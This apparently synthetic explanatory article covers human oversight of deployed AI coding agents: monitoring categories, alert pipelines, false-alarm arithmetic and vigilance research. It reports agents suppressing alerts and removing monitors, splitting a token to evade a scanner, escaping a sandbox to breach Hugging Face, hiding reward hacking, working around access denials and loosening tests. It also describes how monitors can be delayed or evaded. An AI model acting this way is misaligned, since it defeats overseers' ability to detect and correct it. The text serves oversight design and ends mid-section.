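# Keeping human operators engaged while they monitor deployed AI systems

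## What continuous monitoring is, and what connects an operator to the system

Continuous monitoring is the ongoing measurement of an AI system after an organisation has put it to use. Software does part of the work by recording what the system receives, produces and changes, and people do the rest. An operator is a person responsible for watching a running system and stepping in when needed. Some operators do this full time from a control room, while others are ordinary users who supervise a tool on their own screen while doing their job.

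A chain of steps connects the system's behaviour to the operator's action. The system does something, a log records it, part of the log reaches the operator, and the operator has to notice it, work out what it means and act before harm occurs. When a step fails, the operator can become a passive observer who is still formally in charge, and looks no different to a passing manager, but no longer checks, understands or influences what the system does.

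Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) note in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that researchers studied this problem in aviation, nuclear power and industrial production long before modern AI. They see the scale, complexity and opacity of current AI systems as reasons to revisit it.

A hypothetical company sells subscriptions online, and its developers use a coding agent, an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools such as a command line. The agent reads the company's code, edits files, runs tests and prepares changes for release. The developer who gives the agent a task is also its operator.

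### Why testing before release is not enough

Before the company let the agent work on its billing code, it tested the agent on a set of old bugs, and the agent fixed nearly all of them. That result is a less reliable predictor of how the agent will perform over the next year than it seems.

An AI system can respond differently to the same input on two occasions, so a passed test shows only one of its possible behaviours. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) counts this and the variety of real use among the inherent limits of testing in controlled settings. The report comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Conditions also change. Gaube and colleagues point to model drift, a decline in a system's performance over time. If the company switches to a new payment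 provider, fixes that suited the old one may break invoices even though nobody has changed the agent.

Agents widen the gap. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that developers build agents to work flexibly, without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can list every sequence of actions and every failure in advance. They also argue that testing many-step behaviour costs far more than testing single answers, and that most organisations deploying agents cannot afford reliable coverage. Theirs is a position paper, and cheaper testing could weaken the argument about cost, though not the one about listing failures.

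A model may also detect that it is being tested. Rao and colleagues cite instances of this, which raise the suspicion that such models behave differently in real use. They don't confirm it, but the suspicion alone makes a clean test record less valuable.

The company also cannot count on the agent to ask for help when a task is beyond it. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor, lists this expectation among several flawed assumptions. A system may detect high uncertainty but carry on if its designers gave it no way to hand the task to a person.

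### NIST's definition and its six categories

Rao and colleagues define "post-deployment" as the period after an AI system enters at least partial working operation, and "monitoring" as any type of measurement, potentially continuous, such as tracking, evaluation or data collection. They restrict the scope to the system and the components that interact with it directly, which excludes things like the spread of AI through the economy. The definition covers both a monthly spot check and a live dashboard. One workshop participant asked whether "continuous" really means continuous, and the NIST report leaves open how often monitoring should occur.

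The report then sorts monitoring into six categories. The examples in the right-hand column belong to the invented company.

| Category | What it measures | Example: the coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system continues to work as intended | The share of the agent's fixes that developers later undo |
| Operational | Whether the infrastructure provides consistent service | How often the agent stalls on an overloaded server |
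| Human factors | How people and the system interact | How long developers look at a change before they approve it |
| Security | Where the system is open to attack or misuse | Attempts to steer the agent through instructions hidden in a code comment |
| Compliance | Whether the system adheres to laws, standards and internal rules | Whether the agent copies customer data into test files against company policy |
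| Large-scale impacts | Wide downstream effects, including effects on human flourishing | Whether junior developers across the company still learn to write code |

If any category covers an operator's attention, it is human factors. Rao and colleagues write that their evidence "could signal" that this category is relatively underexplored. The evidence came from three workshops in April and May 2025 and from 87 papers. The workshops drew 33 people from federal agencies, 26 outside experts and 157 attendees at a larger meeting, or 216 in total, although the report also gives a figure of more than 250. Reviewers sorted workshop statements and excerpts from the papers into the categories. Human factors had a wider range of unsolved problems than the other categories, and it made up a larger share of the workshop remarks than of the literature.

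This is weak evidence because the method counts how often a subject came up in unrecorded workshops and in a set of papers that grew from a starting list supplied by the centre's own experts. It does not measure what companies do. The specific problems listed under the human-factors heading are more revealing. They cover feedback between people and systems, users' intentions, behaviour and characteristics, neglected usage data, and the burden of collecting feedback, but not whether the person watching a system catches its failures.

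### In the loop and on the loop

How an operator connects to a system depends first on whether the system needs one to run. An operator is "in the loop" if the system waits for their decision before it acts, and "on the loop" if the system acts by itself while they watch and can interrupt.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, tell the two apart with a causal test, which is whether the process would still produce an output if the person were removed. If not, the person was a "gate". If so, the person was a "switch", who could redirect the process but wasn't needed for it to run.

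The difference between being in the loop and on the loop can be small in practice. Suppose the agent has prepared a change to the billing code. If the change goes live only when the developer clicks approve, she is in the loop. If it goes live after ten minutes unless she objects, she is on the loop, and it can go live while she is away from her desk. An older scale of automation places approval and a timed veto on neighbouring levels, which treats the difference as one of degree. Baum and Laux see a difference in kind, because under a timed veto the developer's silence counts as consent.

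The same person is often both in the loop and on the loop. For example, a developer may have to approve every release while the agent edits files and runs tests without asking her. Someone who approves every request without judging it is in the loop but, according to Baum and Laux, provides no oversight. A person on the loop who is prepared and able to intervene may protect better. Baum and Laux's argument is conceptual, so it doesn't establish which arrangement catches more failures.

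Oversight can also happen at different times. The developer can follow the agent's commands as they run. She can review last week's changes on Monday, which helps with future changes but is too late for those already live. She can also decide in advance which folders the agent may touch, and revise that boundary as she learns. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), an exploratory study of software developers, found that they combine these approaches, starting as early as configuration and planning and continuing through ongoing verification. Some combination seems unavoidable. IMDA, Singapore's regulator for information and media technology, calls for meaningful human control in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), but acknowledges that continuous human oversight of all agent workflows becomes impractical at scale.

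### Control and oversight

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes between control and oversight, terms that laws and company policies often use interchangeably. Control aims to prevent failures through technical and operational means, before or during operation. Oversight takes place after the fact, or at the level of policy and governance, and aims to detect failures, remedy them or create incentives against future ones. For example, a rule that blocks an agent from the live customer database is a form of control, while a monthly review of incidents involving the agent is a form of oversight.

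The operator's work falls on both sides of this division. When the developer watches commands scroll past and stops one, Manheim and Homewood call this active oversight, which triggers a control. Other authors use "oversight" for the whole job. Gaube and colleagues define it as deliberate human activity that includes monitoring and intervening, and they divide it into three layers: people who halt or override single outputs in real time, people who look for drift across many outputs and retrain the system, and people who enforce regulations and contracts.

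Some of this disagreement comes from how people define the system. Manheim and Homewood themselves show that a production line with a human quality inspector can count as one system with a person in the loop, or as an automated line with separate oversight, depending on where one draws the boundary. Under either description, detecting a failure and preventing its effects are different abilities, and an organisation can give an operator the first without the second.

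Manheim and Homewood also make a claim that applies directly to the coding agent. They argue that people cannot meaningfully oversee a language model's code changes to complex systems in real time, because even the developers working on those systems very often do not understand what a change will do. They think tests and formal guarantees can help instead. They do not test their claim about oversight, and it seems too sweeping. It is persuasive for a subtle change to how the billing code rounds prices, but much less so for a command that deletes a folder, which a developer can recognise as dangerous at a glance.

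### Situation awareness

An operator, whether in the loop or on it, has to know what is going on. The standard term for this is situation awareness, which the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley divided into three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and anticipating what comes next. *Situational Awareness*, an overview page from the engineers' association IEEE, illustrates perception with a pilot reading altitude and heading, and describes each level as dependent on those below it.

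In the billing example, the developer perceives that the agent has edited the price-rounding function and a test file in the same batch. She understands that the test now passes because the agent loosened it. She anticipates that the next billing run will send out wrong invoices.

*Situation awareness errors in anesthesia and critical care*, a study of 200 cases from a critical incident reporting system, reproduces Endsley's taxonomy of how each level can fail. Perception can fail because the data are unavailable or hard to detect, or because the person doesn't look, misreads what is there or forgets it. Comprehension fails when someone's mental model of the system is incomplete or wrong, or when they rely too much on default values. Anticipation fails when, for instance, they assume that a current trend will continue. Whether the data were available matters for assigning blame, because an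 operator who never received them could not have avoided the error by being more diligent.

The definition carries over easily from cockpits and operating theatres to AI systems, because it names no particular machine. The frequency of each error carries over less easily, because the operator works from different evidence. An altimeter shows altitude, but an agent's written reasoning may not reflect what drove its actions, and its reports can conceal failures, as Mitchell and colleagues note from earlier studies. A developer can therefore read everything on her screen carefully and still be wrong about what the agent did.

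### What a meaningful connection requires

An operator has a meaningful connection to an AI system when they can see and understand its relevant behaviour, have the time, means and authority to change it, and are willing to do so. This working definition is close to an existing one.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk, and ask what a person needs in order to achieve it. They arrive at four conditions:

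- causal power: the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects;
- epistemic access: the person knows enough about the situation, including which action would reduce the risk;
- self-control: the person can decide on a course of action and follow it through;
- fitting intentions: the person wants to reduce the risk.

The first three together amount to moral responsibility in their account. An operator who lacked one of them when a system failed was therefore not morally responsible for the failure, regardless of the job description.

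The two definitions mostly match. Seeing and understanding are separate parts of epistemic access, because a better display can fix a problem with seeing without improving understanding. Means and authority are forms of causal power, and willingness corresponds to fitting intentions. Time affects both epistemic access and causal power. Sterz and colleagues observe that a few seconds' warning may be too little time to grasp a situation, and that an operator may not be able to press an override that is available for only a split second.

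Sterz and colleagues list self-control separately, which the working definition does not, and include in it the ability to keep paying attention. Their example is a job overseeing autonomous vehicles that is so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. Under the working definition, that person no longer sees the relevant behaviour. Listing self-control separately helps direct attention to the job as well as the display. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on co-design workshops and theories of work design, builds on this by linking self-control to a stimulating task and to autonomy.

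Neither definition provides a measurement. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much is enough, because that depends on the system. A factory robot may need a stop button, while a tool for ranking university applicants may only need a way to disregard its output. An operator could also meet every condition and still miss a particular failure.

### How an operator can be present and still disconnected

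The developer can sit in front of the agent all afternoon and still lack any one of these things. She does not see the relevant behaviour if her panel shows that all tests passed but an edit to a shared settings file appears only in a log that the monitoring software never shows her. *Vibe-GUIDE* (2026), which presents an interface for supervising coding agents, makes the related point that checks such as test results do not necessarily reveal how a change fits into the surrounding code. Showing her everything would not solve this, because nobody can follow it all.

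She may see the edit but not understand it, perhaps because the agent wrote most of that part of the code. In a survey for *Hedwig* (2026), a system that adjusts how much a coding agent may do alone, 12 of 21 experienced users named losing their understanding of the code as a leading concern, and 13 named subtle bugs that pass review. The survey was small and measured concerns rather than actual losses. But 20 of the 21 had programmed for at least eight years, so inexperience does not explain their answers.

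The operator doesn't have enough time to intervene if the agent can delete a database table faster than she can read the command. She has no means of intervening if the stop button closes the chat window but leaves the job running in the background. Sterz and colleagues call these pseudo-options, meaning options that only seem to give a person influence.

An operator can lack authority even when the stop button works. Perhaps only the release manager may halt a billing run, and he is in a meeting. Or the operator is allowed to halt it but expects trouble if the agent turns out to have been right, a hesitation that EDPS describes among operators of automated systems generally. EDPS also cites the algorithm that Ofqual, the English exams regulator, used to standardise school grades in 2020. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, but an external advisory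 group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

Gaube and colleagues consider such an arrangement, in which people are responsible for harm they cannot prevent, the most serious failure of poorly designed oversight because it creates an illusion of human control. The overseers may sense that they lack control. *Don't blame me* (2026) found that overseers without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash, than overseers with a meaningful choice. This is evidence about how people see their own part in a failure, but it does not show that overseers without a choice would have watched less carefully.

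Willingness is the easiest condition to overlook, since the developer has no wish to harm anyone. But she is supervising the agent while using it to get her own work done, which Mitchell and colleagues consider typical of people who work with agents. Sterz and colleagues describe a similar conflict in hiring, where one person has to pick the best candidates and also guard against unfairness in the system that ranks them. If the company judges the developer by the number of tasks she closes, the time she spends checking the agent hurts her evaluation.

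## How monitoring decides what a person gets to see

The developer who supervises the billing agent never sees most of what it does. The company's agents may run hundreds of thousands of commands a day, and software selects the few that reach a person. The software logs what the agents do, scores the log for signs of trouble, raises an alert when a score passes a threshold, ranks the alerts by severity and places them in a queue. A person then judges each alert, and the company uses those judgements to adjust the monitor. A failure can be missed at any of these steps, with nothing on the operator's screen to show it.

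### What each step loses

Later monitoring steps can use only what was logged. If an agent starts a script that changes customer records, and the log contains the command that started the script but not the changes, no later step can recover those changes. Agents can also interfere with the monitoring. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had suppressed security alerts during a coding task and another had removed a safety monitor, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*.

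Scoring reduces a long record to a number or a category. Some monitors apply fixed rules, such as a ban on certain commands, while others use a language model to judge whether the agent is following its instructions. A monitor that scores one action at a time misses what the actions do together. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that encountered a scanner for access tokens, the digital keys that let a program into another system. The model split a token into two disguised fragments and rejoined them only when the program ran, so the scanner never encountered the whole token. Each step could look acceptable on its own, even though OpenAI would not have approved the result.

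OpenAI then built a monitor that examines everything the agent has done on a task so far. It can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the agent may continue. OpenAI tested it by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, and the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour. The test covered only known failures, so it gives little idea of how well the monitor would catch new ones.

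The operator sees only actions whose scores reach the threshold, so an action that scores just below it is as hidden as one that scores zero. Lowering the threshold shows the operator more real failures, but also more harmless events.

Ranking events by severity depends on someone's judgment of what is serious. OpenAI rated all the failures that its new safeguards missed in the replay as low severity. In one, the model looked through other machines without a good reason and tried unsuccessfully to enter some that belonged to other employees. Another company's security team might well have ranked that near the top. Ranking events one by one also hides problems that accumulate. A one-cent rounding error should rank low if it happens once, but higher if the agent has repeated it on a million invoices.

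The queue delays review. If the alert about the rounding change arrives on Friday evening and a reviewer doesn't open it until Monday, the weekend's invoices will already have gone out.

After monitoring shows a person a real failure, that person may dismiss it, or recognise it but not tell anyone who can stop the system. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that as early as late May, an internal team had seen an agent use an improvised message board and reach the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the message board or what the agents' communication meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*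 (2026) adds that a security tool had raised an alert on 27 June. The alert did not stop the evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

The breach happened during internal evaluations, but a company with deployed agents can lose a warning in the same way. OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

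The company learns only from the alerts that someone reviewed, so earlier misses affect later monitoring. Failures below the threshold never become examples, so the monitor gets better only at recognising the kinds of failure it already catches. If a reviewer wrongly dismisses the rounding alert, the company may even tune the monitor to ignore the next one.

Feedback to the agent carries a different risk, because a model that receives less reward whenever its reasoning reveals misconduct may learn to conceal the misconduct. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* reports that OpenAI has observed agents that kept exploiting flaws in their training rewards while hiding this in their written reasoning. To keep such behaviour visible, OpenAI leaves the reward unchanged when a training example triggers a monitor, although this gives up a direct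 way of discouraging it.

### OpenAI's monitoring of its coding agents

OpenAI runs such a pipeline on the coding agents that its own employees use. In March 2026, a language model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, reviewed each session after it ended, according to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026). NDTV Profit and Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* describe an expanded version that OpenAI published on 29 October. Codex, in the table, is OpenAI's coding agent.

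| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Standard internal coding sessions, with less than 0.1% of traffic left out | All internal Codex traffic, and training runs and evaluations of the most capable models |
| What the monitor examines | The full conversation, the model's written reasoning, its tool calls and their outputs | Recent conversation, reasoning and tool use; in suspicious cases also the agent's full history and network logs |
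| When it examines a session | Within 30 minutes of the session's end | At the end of each turn, and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work |
| What reaches people | About 1,000 moderate alerts in five months, and none at the highest severity from real use | High-priority alerts, typically within 15 minutes where paging is on; paging is off for internal Codex |

The March figures imply a very selective filter. Tens of millions of trajectories produced a thousand alerts in five months, or about seven a day. If a trajectory is roughly a conversation, at most one conversation in 10,000 led to a moderate alert. Many of those alerts came from OpenAI staff deliberately provoking bad behaviour to test the system, so there were even fewer genuine incidents.

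The small number of alerts could mean that the agents behaved well, that the threshold was high, or that the monitor missed a great deal. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet measure with confidence how many failures the monitor missed in real traffic. It found that the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported separately, as well as others that nobody had reported. This is encouraging, but employees can report only the failures they notice, and those may also be the easiest for a monitor to catch. OpenAI's latest monitor also achieved a perfect result in tests where an agent tried to sabotage code changes, but the company considers these tests easier in several respects than monitoring real use.

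In one case from the March disclosure, an agent got an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways around it, including building a suspicious piece of code in small steps so that no single step looked wrong. It eventually switched to a permitted approach. OpenAI found that its instructions to the agent had encouraged the behaviour and rewrote them. Similar incidents then became less frequent but did not stop. A reviewer who had marked the alert as resolved because the agent complied in the end would have missed the cause.

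Coverage is less certain than the March figure suggests. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined the internal traffic of agents that ran on GPT-5.5 or a stronger model. It estimated that only about 75% to 94% of this traffic qualified for monitoring, as CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports. The two figures cover different periods and possibly different traffic, so they do not directly contradict each other, but the gap METR estimated is many times larger than the one the company had reported.

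A joint exercise by METR and another research group, Redwood Research, also found a weakness in the timing of reviews. According to Diario TI, the monitor started only when the agent handed control back to the user, so an agent that kept working could postpone its own review indefinitely. A promise to review every session within 30 minutes of its end would not prevent this delay. The October system also checks an agent whenever it summarises its earlier work, and OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. METR and Redwood tested the version in use until 21 July and did not evaluate the later changes.

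Two results from the October update concern speed. In September a model in a training run reached the internet from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI also replayed the recorded behaviour from the Hugging Face incident, during which its misalignment monitors had not been running. In the replay, the new system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents' first escape and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The September case is the stronger evidence because nobody knew in advance what to look for, whereas OpenAI had already studied the Hugging Face incident in detail when it ran the replay.

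### How many alerts are real

A monitor can be accurate on individual actions and still produce a queue of almost entirely false alarms, partly because when real problems are rare, even a low error rate can flag many more harmless actions than harmful ones. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that being able to detect a problem in one trajectory is not the same as raising useful alerts across millions of them.

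Three quantities determine the share of alerts that are real. The base rate is the share of all actions that are harmful. The catch rate is the share of harmful actions that the monitor flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that it flags. Together they give:

share of alerts that are real = (base rate × catch rate) ÷ (base rate × catch rate + (1 − base rate) × false alarm rate)

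Suppose the company's agents take 1,000,000 actions a day and 100 of them are harmful. The monitor catches 83% of harmful actions and raises a false alarm on 0.4% of harmless ones. It therefore flags 83 harmful actions, misses 17, and flags about 4,000 harmless ones. The reviewers receive about 4,080 alerts, of which 2% are for harmful actions.

At one minute per alert, one day's alerts take 68 hours to review, so the company would need eight or nine people working eight-hour days without breaks. Alerts that require reading code would probably take longer than a minute each.

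The next table changes one or two of the assumptions at a time.

| Change to the example | Alerts a day | Share that are real | Reviewing time a day | Harmful actions missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 4,080 | 2% | 68 hours | 17 |
| Catch rate rises to 100% | 4,100 | 2.4% | 68 hours | 0 |
| False alarm rate falls to 0.04% | 480 | 17% | 8 hours | 17 |
| False alarm rate falls to 0.04% and catch rate to 50% | 450 | 11% | 7.5 hours | 50 |
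| Harmful actions rise to 1,000 | 4,830 | 17% | 80 hours | 170 |

Catching every harmful action barely changes the reviewers' workload, because harmless actions outnumber harmful ones by about 10,000 to one and cause nearly all the alerts. Cutting false alarms to a tenth makes the queue manageable for one person. Without a better monitor, the usual way to cut them is to raise the alert threshold. In the fourth row, this shrinks the queue but makes the monitor miss half of the harmful actions. The last row shows that the same monitor looks much more reliable when the agents behave worse. A team that judges its monitor by the share of alerts that are real could therefore think the monitor had improved when the agents had become worse.

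The same calculation applies to a classifier that decides which actions an agent may take without asking for approval.

A second automated monitor can also shorten the queue by filtering alerts before a person sees them. Suppose it checks the 4,080 alerts in the example, keeping 90% of the real ones and letting through 5% of the false ones. About 75 real alerts and 200 false ones remain. A person can review those in under five hours, and 27% of them are real. However, the second monitor also discards alerts for eight real failures, bringing the total missed to 25.

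OpenAI's October system applies this idea in up to four stages. First, activation probes, which are small classifiers, look for worrying patterns in a model's internal activity. They are tuned to miss little, so they produce many false alarms. A language model then reviews the flagged activity. If it also finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reconstructs the case and can read the monitored agent's full history and run code in isolation. For sensitive work, a further stage compares the conversation with outside evidence, such as network logs, before deciding whether to alert a person. Internal Codex traffic skips the probes and starts with the language model.

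Comparing the agent's account with outside evidence matters most when that account is misleading. Without that comparison, adding a second model helps less than the models' separate error rates suggest if they share weaknesses. A harmless script that confuses the first model may also confuse the second, and a well-disguised failure may pass both. OpenAI found that monitors using its GPT-5.6 Sol model detected significantly more cases than those using two related models, Terra and Luna, although part of the advantage came from instructions it had tuned for Sol. According to Diario TI, OpenAI's October post gives no numerical detection rates, so outsiders can't calculate how many of the company's alerts are real.

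### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue is the decline in the attention people give to alerts when most turn out to be false or unimportant. In the example, a reviewer dismisses about 48 false alarms for every real failure. Someone who dismissed every alert without opening it would be right 98% of the time, so a company cannot tell from overall accuracy whether the reviewer is still reading the alerts. It would have to count how many of the real alerts the reviewer recognised.

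Reviewers can have good reason to speed up. If 40 alerts in a row have come from the same harmless nightly script, spending less time on the forty-first is sensible. But a harmful change to that script would produce an alert that looks the same.

OpenAI's monitoring software runs around the clock, but Diario TI reports that false alarms prevent the company from paging staff day and night about all its systems. Only training runs of its most advanced models can trigger a page at any hour. Pages for most other traffic go out only during working hours. OpenAI has switched off pages for internal Codex traffic, so alerts about those coding agents don't summon anyone, even though all of their traffic is monitored.

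This is a reasonable way to protect people's attention, and it makes the remaining pages more credible. But it is evidence of how a company makes staffing decisions and doesn't measure how a reviewer's scrutiny declines. OpenAI is working on a safeguard that would pause the activity if no one dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes. That would limit the harm from an unread alert, but it would also interrupt legitimate work whenever a false alarm went unanswered.

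The pressure is similar when the user is the reviewer. The first version of OpenAI's trajectory monitor was deliberately cautious, and the company has since tuned it to interrupt users less often. OpenAI aims to do this without weakening the safeguards. As the table above suggests, this is difficult because fewer interruptions mean more missed failures unless the monitor gets better at telling harmful actions from harmless ones.

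### Failures that raise no alert

An operator who sees only alerts learns only about the kinds of failure the monitor can recognise. Suppose the billing agent starts applying discounts before tax in some parts of the code and after tax in others. It breaks no security rule, touches no forbidden file and passes its tests. The alert queue stays empty, and the operator could easily conclude that all is well.

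One remedy is to read a random sample of unflagged activity, since the monitor does not determine which of these actions are sampled. If the discount problem affects 1% of the agent's actions, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one case. Reading the sample takes five hours at a minute per action. The reviewer still has to recognise the problem, which may require looking at several actions together.

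Random sampling works poorly for rare failures. In the earlier example, the monitor missed 17 harmful actions among nearly a million unflagged ones. At that rate, a reviewer who read 300 unflagged actions every day would come across a harmful one about twice a year.

Finding a single missed action this way would take nearly 200 days of reading, or about 1,000 hours of work.

Software can review much larger samples than people can. OpenAI uses a language model to review suspicious cases, and also sends it a random 5% of the activity that its probes did not flag. At that rate, in the example, the second model would examine about 50,000 unflagged actions a day, including, on average, slightly less than one of the 17 that the first monitor missed. But a failure that neither model recognises would still not reach a person, so a small sample for people would cover different gaps from a large one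 for software. Rao and colleagues list the balance between automated and human-validated monitoring as an open question in the field.

Scheduled reassessment means testing the system again at set times, whether or not anything has raised an alert. Rao and colleagues consider repeated testing after deployment a necessary complement to testing before release. The company could rerun its old billing bugs every month, add recent cases, and compare the results with the previous month's. This can expose a decline too slow to make any single day look unusual. The company should also check whether the monitor's log still covers every tool the agent can use and whether its threshold still makes sense. Scheduled tests alone are not enough, because switching to a new model or payment provider can make last week's results obsolete.

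User reports come from people who experience the consequences of an agent's mistakes. A customer can report a wrong invoice without knowing how the agent failed. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using reasoning models to search real conversations for user responses that suggest a model has done something wrong, and then to diagnose the problem. Nobody has to define the failure beforehand, but the method depends on users noticing and reacting. A customer whom the agent undercharges may never complain.

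Some problems are visible only across many sessions. Skumanich and Kim (2026), in *Post-Deployment Observability as a Foundation for Well-Being-Aligned Human–AI Co-Evolution*, give the example of a writing assistant whose output suits each team that uses it but gradually fills the organisation with near-identical narratives. They propose tracking patterns such as sudden changes in volume and repeated structures, and having people interpret whatever stands out. For the billing agent, a chart of the average discount each week might reveal a problem that no individual alert would. Their proposal is conceptual, and they don't measure how many problems it finds.

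### The privacy cost of reading logs

The details that make a log useful to a monitor can also make it intrusive. A coding agent's session may contain a customer's address, a password pasted by mistake, or a developer's complaint about a colleague. OpenAI's March system gave the monitor the whole conversation but showed people only the interactions that appeared problematic. This limits how many employees' sessions other people read, though software still processes all of them.

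Random samples work against that protection. They are useful because they include sessions that nobody suspects, so a reviewer will mostly read the work of people who have done nothing wrong. The company can reduce the intrusion by telling developers about the sampling, restricting who may read the sessions and deleting them afterwards. It can also mask personal details, but a reviewer who sees only masked customer names may not notice that the agent has sent one customer's invoice to another.

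OpenAI applies less human review to customers' use of its models than to its own. For some customers using its most capable models, it does not routinely send flagged cases to its own reviewers. The system can pause a conversation and give the user information to review, and business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams. OpenAI also honours agreements to retain none of a customer's data, which can leave the monitor with less context. The customer's operator may then be the only person able to investigate.

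Skumanich and Kim would avoid much of the problem by collecting system-wide patterns without identifying users, tracking them across sessions or storing raw content. A company could still learn that average discounts had changed, but to find out why, someone would have to open particular customers' records, which would not exist under the strictest version of the scheme.

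## Why people who only watch miss rare failures

A failure that reaches the operator's screen can still go unnoticed. Suppose the billing agent switches off a test that keeps failing, and its log records this in plain words. The developer has the log open in a side window and scrolls past the line. Psychologists have identified four effects that could explain her miss, and everyday talk of "complacency" runs them together:

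- The vigilance decrement is the fall in a watcher's detection of rare signals as a watch goes on.
- Automation complacency means checking an automated system too little because it usually works.
- Automation bias means accepting an automated system's output over contrary evidence, or without looking for any.
- The low-prevalence effect means that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

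All four end in the same miss, so a company has to look at the circumstances to tell them apart.

| Effect | Pattern that points to it | The developer and the disabled test |
|---|---|---|
| Vigilance decrement | Misses increase during a session and fall after a break | She would have caught the line at 9:00 but misses it at 9:50 |
| Automation complacency | Misses fall when watching is the only task | She is writing her own code while the log scrolls |
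| Automation bias | The operator accepts a wrong output although contrary evidence is within reach | She accepts the agent's summary, which describes the change as safe |
| Low-prevalence effect | The same operator catches the same failure more often when failures are common | She skims because the last 500 lines were fine |

A single miss can have more than one cause, and the causes need different remedies. A coffee break may restore the developer's attention after a long watch, but it will not make her question a summary she trusts.

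### The vigilance decrement

*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts how Norman Mackworth studied, for the British air force in the 1940s, why radar operators on aircraft missed German submarines. He modeled the job with a laboratory test in which people watched a pointer move around a blank clock face in equal steps. Every so often the pointer jumped two steps at once, and the watcher had to respond. Anyone paying attention could easily see the double jumps, so poor eyesight could not explain the misses.

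Sessions lasted more than two hours, and *Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance* notes that even highly motivated people found it hard to stay attentive that long without making mistakes. In Mackworth's 1948 results, watchers missed more double jumps as the session went on, and much of the increase came early.

Researchers in the following years measured the decrement as an increase in missed targets over the course of a task, according to *The vigilance decrement*, a history of the field's first 75 years. By this measure, someone who misses 40% of signals throughout a watch performs badly but shows no decrement. A few researchers also timed the responses. In one early experiment, people reacted more slowly as a watch of 40 to 50 minutes went on, and an interruption after 40 minutes helped.

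There is little evidence from real workplaces. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* counts 608 studies of the vigilance decrement in Medline, a medical database, but only four from real work. In one, detection fell after 30 minutes among radar operators looking for submarines and after 45 minutes among those looking for aircraft, but the report gave few details and omitted the number of participants. Another study mixed simulated data into live air traffic and found no decrement among 16 operators. Rotating operators every half-hour is therefore a reasonable guess, but field research does not establish that attention fails at that point.

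### Boredom or exhaustion

Psychologists disagree about why detection falls. Some think that monotonous watching is understimulating, so thoughts drift and responses become automatic. Others think that it demands continuous effort, which uses up mental resources faster than the watcher can restore them.

Joel Warm, Raja Parasuraman and Gerald Matthews defended the resource explanation in a 2008 review, *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful*. They noted that people who do such tasks report high workload and stress, which is hard to explain if the task merely leaves them idle. But staying alert through a boring task also takes effort, so these reports don't rule out boredom as the start of the problem. The benefit of a break doesn't show which explanation is right either, because a break both ends the monotony and gives the watcher a rest.

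The two explanations support different designs for monitoring work. If understimulation is the cause, the company should give the operator more to do, such as investigating part of the log or predicting the agent's next step. If exhaustion is the cause, this extra work could make her miss more failures. The company should then shorten her monitoring sessions and make failures easier to distinguish from normal activity, so she has less to hold in memory.

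Shorter watches and regular breaks make sense under both explanations, so a company can adopt them before the dispute is settled. An extra task is riskier, so the company could test it by comparing operators' catch rates early and late in a shift, with and without the task. The company can also tell from the catch rates whether the task helps only by replacing the watching with something more interesting.

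### Automation complacency

An operator can also miss failures because her attention is on something else. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested this in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993) with 40 people in a flight simulation on a personal computer. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the gauges. The system's reliability either stayed constant or alternated between high and low every ten minutes.

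*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes an experiment with this design in more detail. The 24 participants, aged 19 to 43, completed four 30-minute sessions. In every ten-minute block, 16 faults occurred on four gauges. The automation detected and corrected most of them. When it missed one, the participant had ten seconds to notice that a pointer had moved off centre and press the right key.

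For participants with constant reliability, the automation caught either 14 or nine of the 16 faults in every block. For the others, it alternated between these two levels. The researchers told everyone to focus on steering and fuel, but warned them that the automation was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

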